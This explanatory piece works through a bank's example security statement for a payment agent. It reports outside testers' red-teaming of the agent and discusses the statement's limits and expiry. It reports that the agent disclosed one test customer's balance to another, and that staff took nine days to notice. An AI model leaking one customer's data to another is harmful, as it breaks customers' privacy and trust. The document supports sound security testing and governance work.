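> From 2 to 27 March 2026, four outside testers spent 640 hours trying to make version 4.2 of the agent start a payment that the customer had not asked for. They knew the design and had ordinary customer accounts, but no inside help. They made 300 attempts, based on about 30 ideas, and none succeeded. However, the agent revealed one test customer's balance to another, and our staff took nine days to notice the attack. We repaired the balance fault in version 4.3. In April the same testers spent three days trying to get round the repair and repeated the 300 payment attempts on version 4.3, all without success. We have not yet solved the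 slow detection, and the head of fraud will report on it by 31 May. At the highest success rate consistent with the March test, a fraudster with similar skills, tools and access would have about a 5% chance of success in 11 hours. We make no forecast for longer attacks, insiders or better tools. If an attack succeeds, software outside the model limits each payment to £50 and stops payments to any new recipient at £500. This statement expires on 30 June 2026, or earlier if the supplier changes the model; if we change the agent's functions, permissions, payment instructions or limits; if more than 5,000 customers use it; if a published attack works on it; or if anyone obtains an unauthorised payment.

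The board may find 11 hours disappointing after a promise of 600. But it also learns from the statement that a successful fraudster gets £50 at a time, which is probably more important. It can also see that it should next spend money on detecting thefts sooner, because nine days is a long time for them to continue unnoticed.

Applying the 11-hour figure from version 4.2 to version 4.3 is a judgement, because it assumes that the repair didn't weaken anything else. Repeating the 300 attempts checks that assumption, but only against the same fixed set of attacks. The expiry date is also a judgement. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that AI tools can complete would grow by a little over half in three months, so a more cautious bank might choose a shorter period.

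In this example, the statement would have lapsed before August even without an expiry date if the bank had by then raised the payment limit to £1,000 and was serving 400,000 customers. Someone has to be responsible for noticing such changes, and the bank should decide in advance how to respond. It could require customers to approve every payment in the app until testers have attacked the new version.
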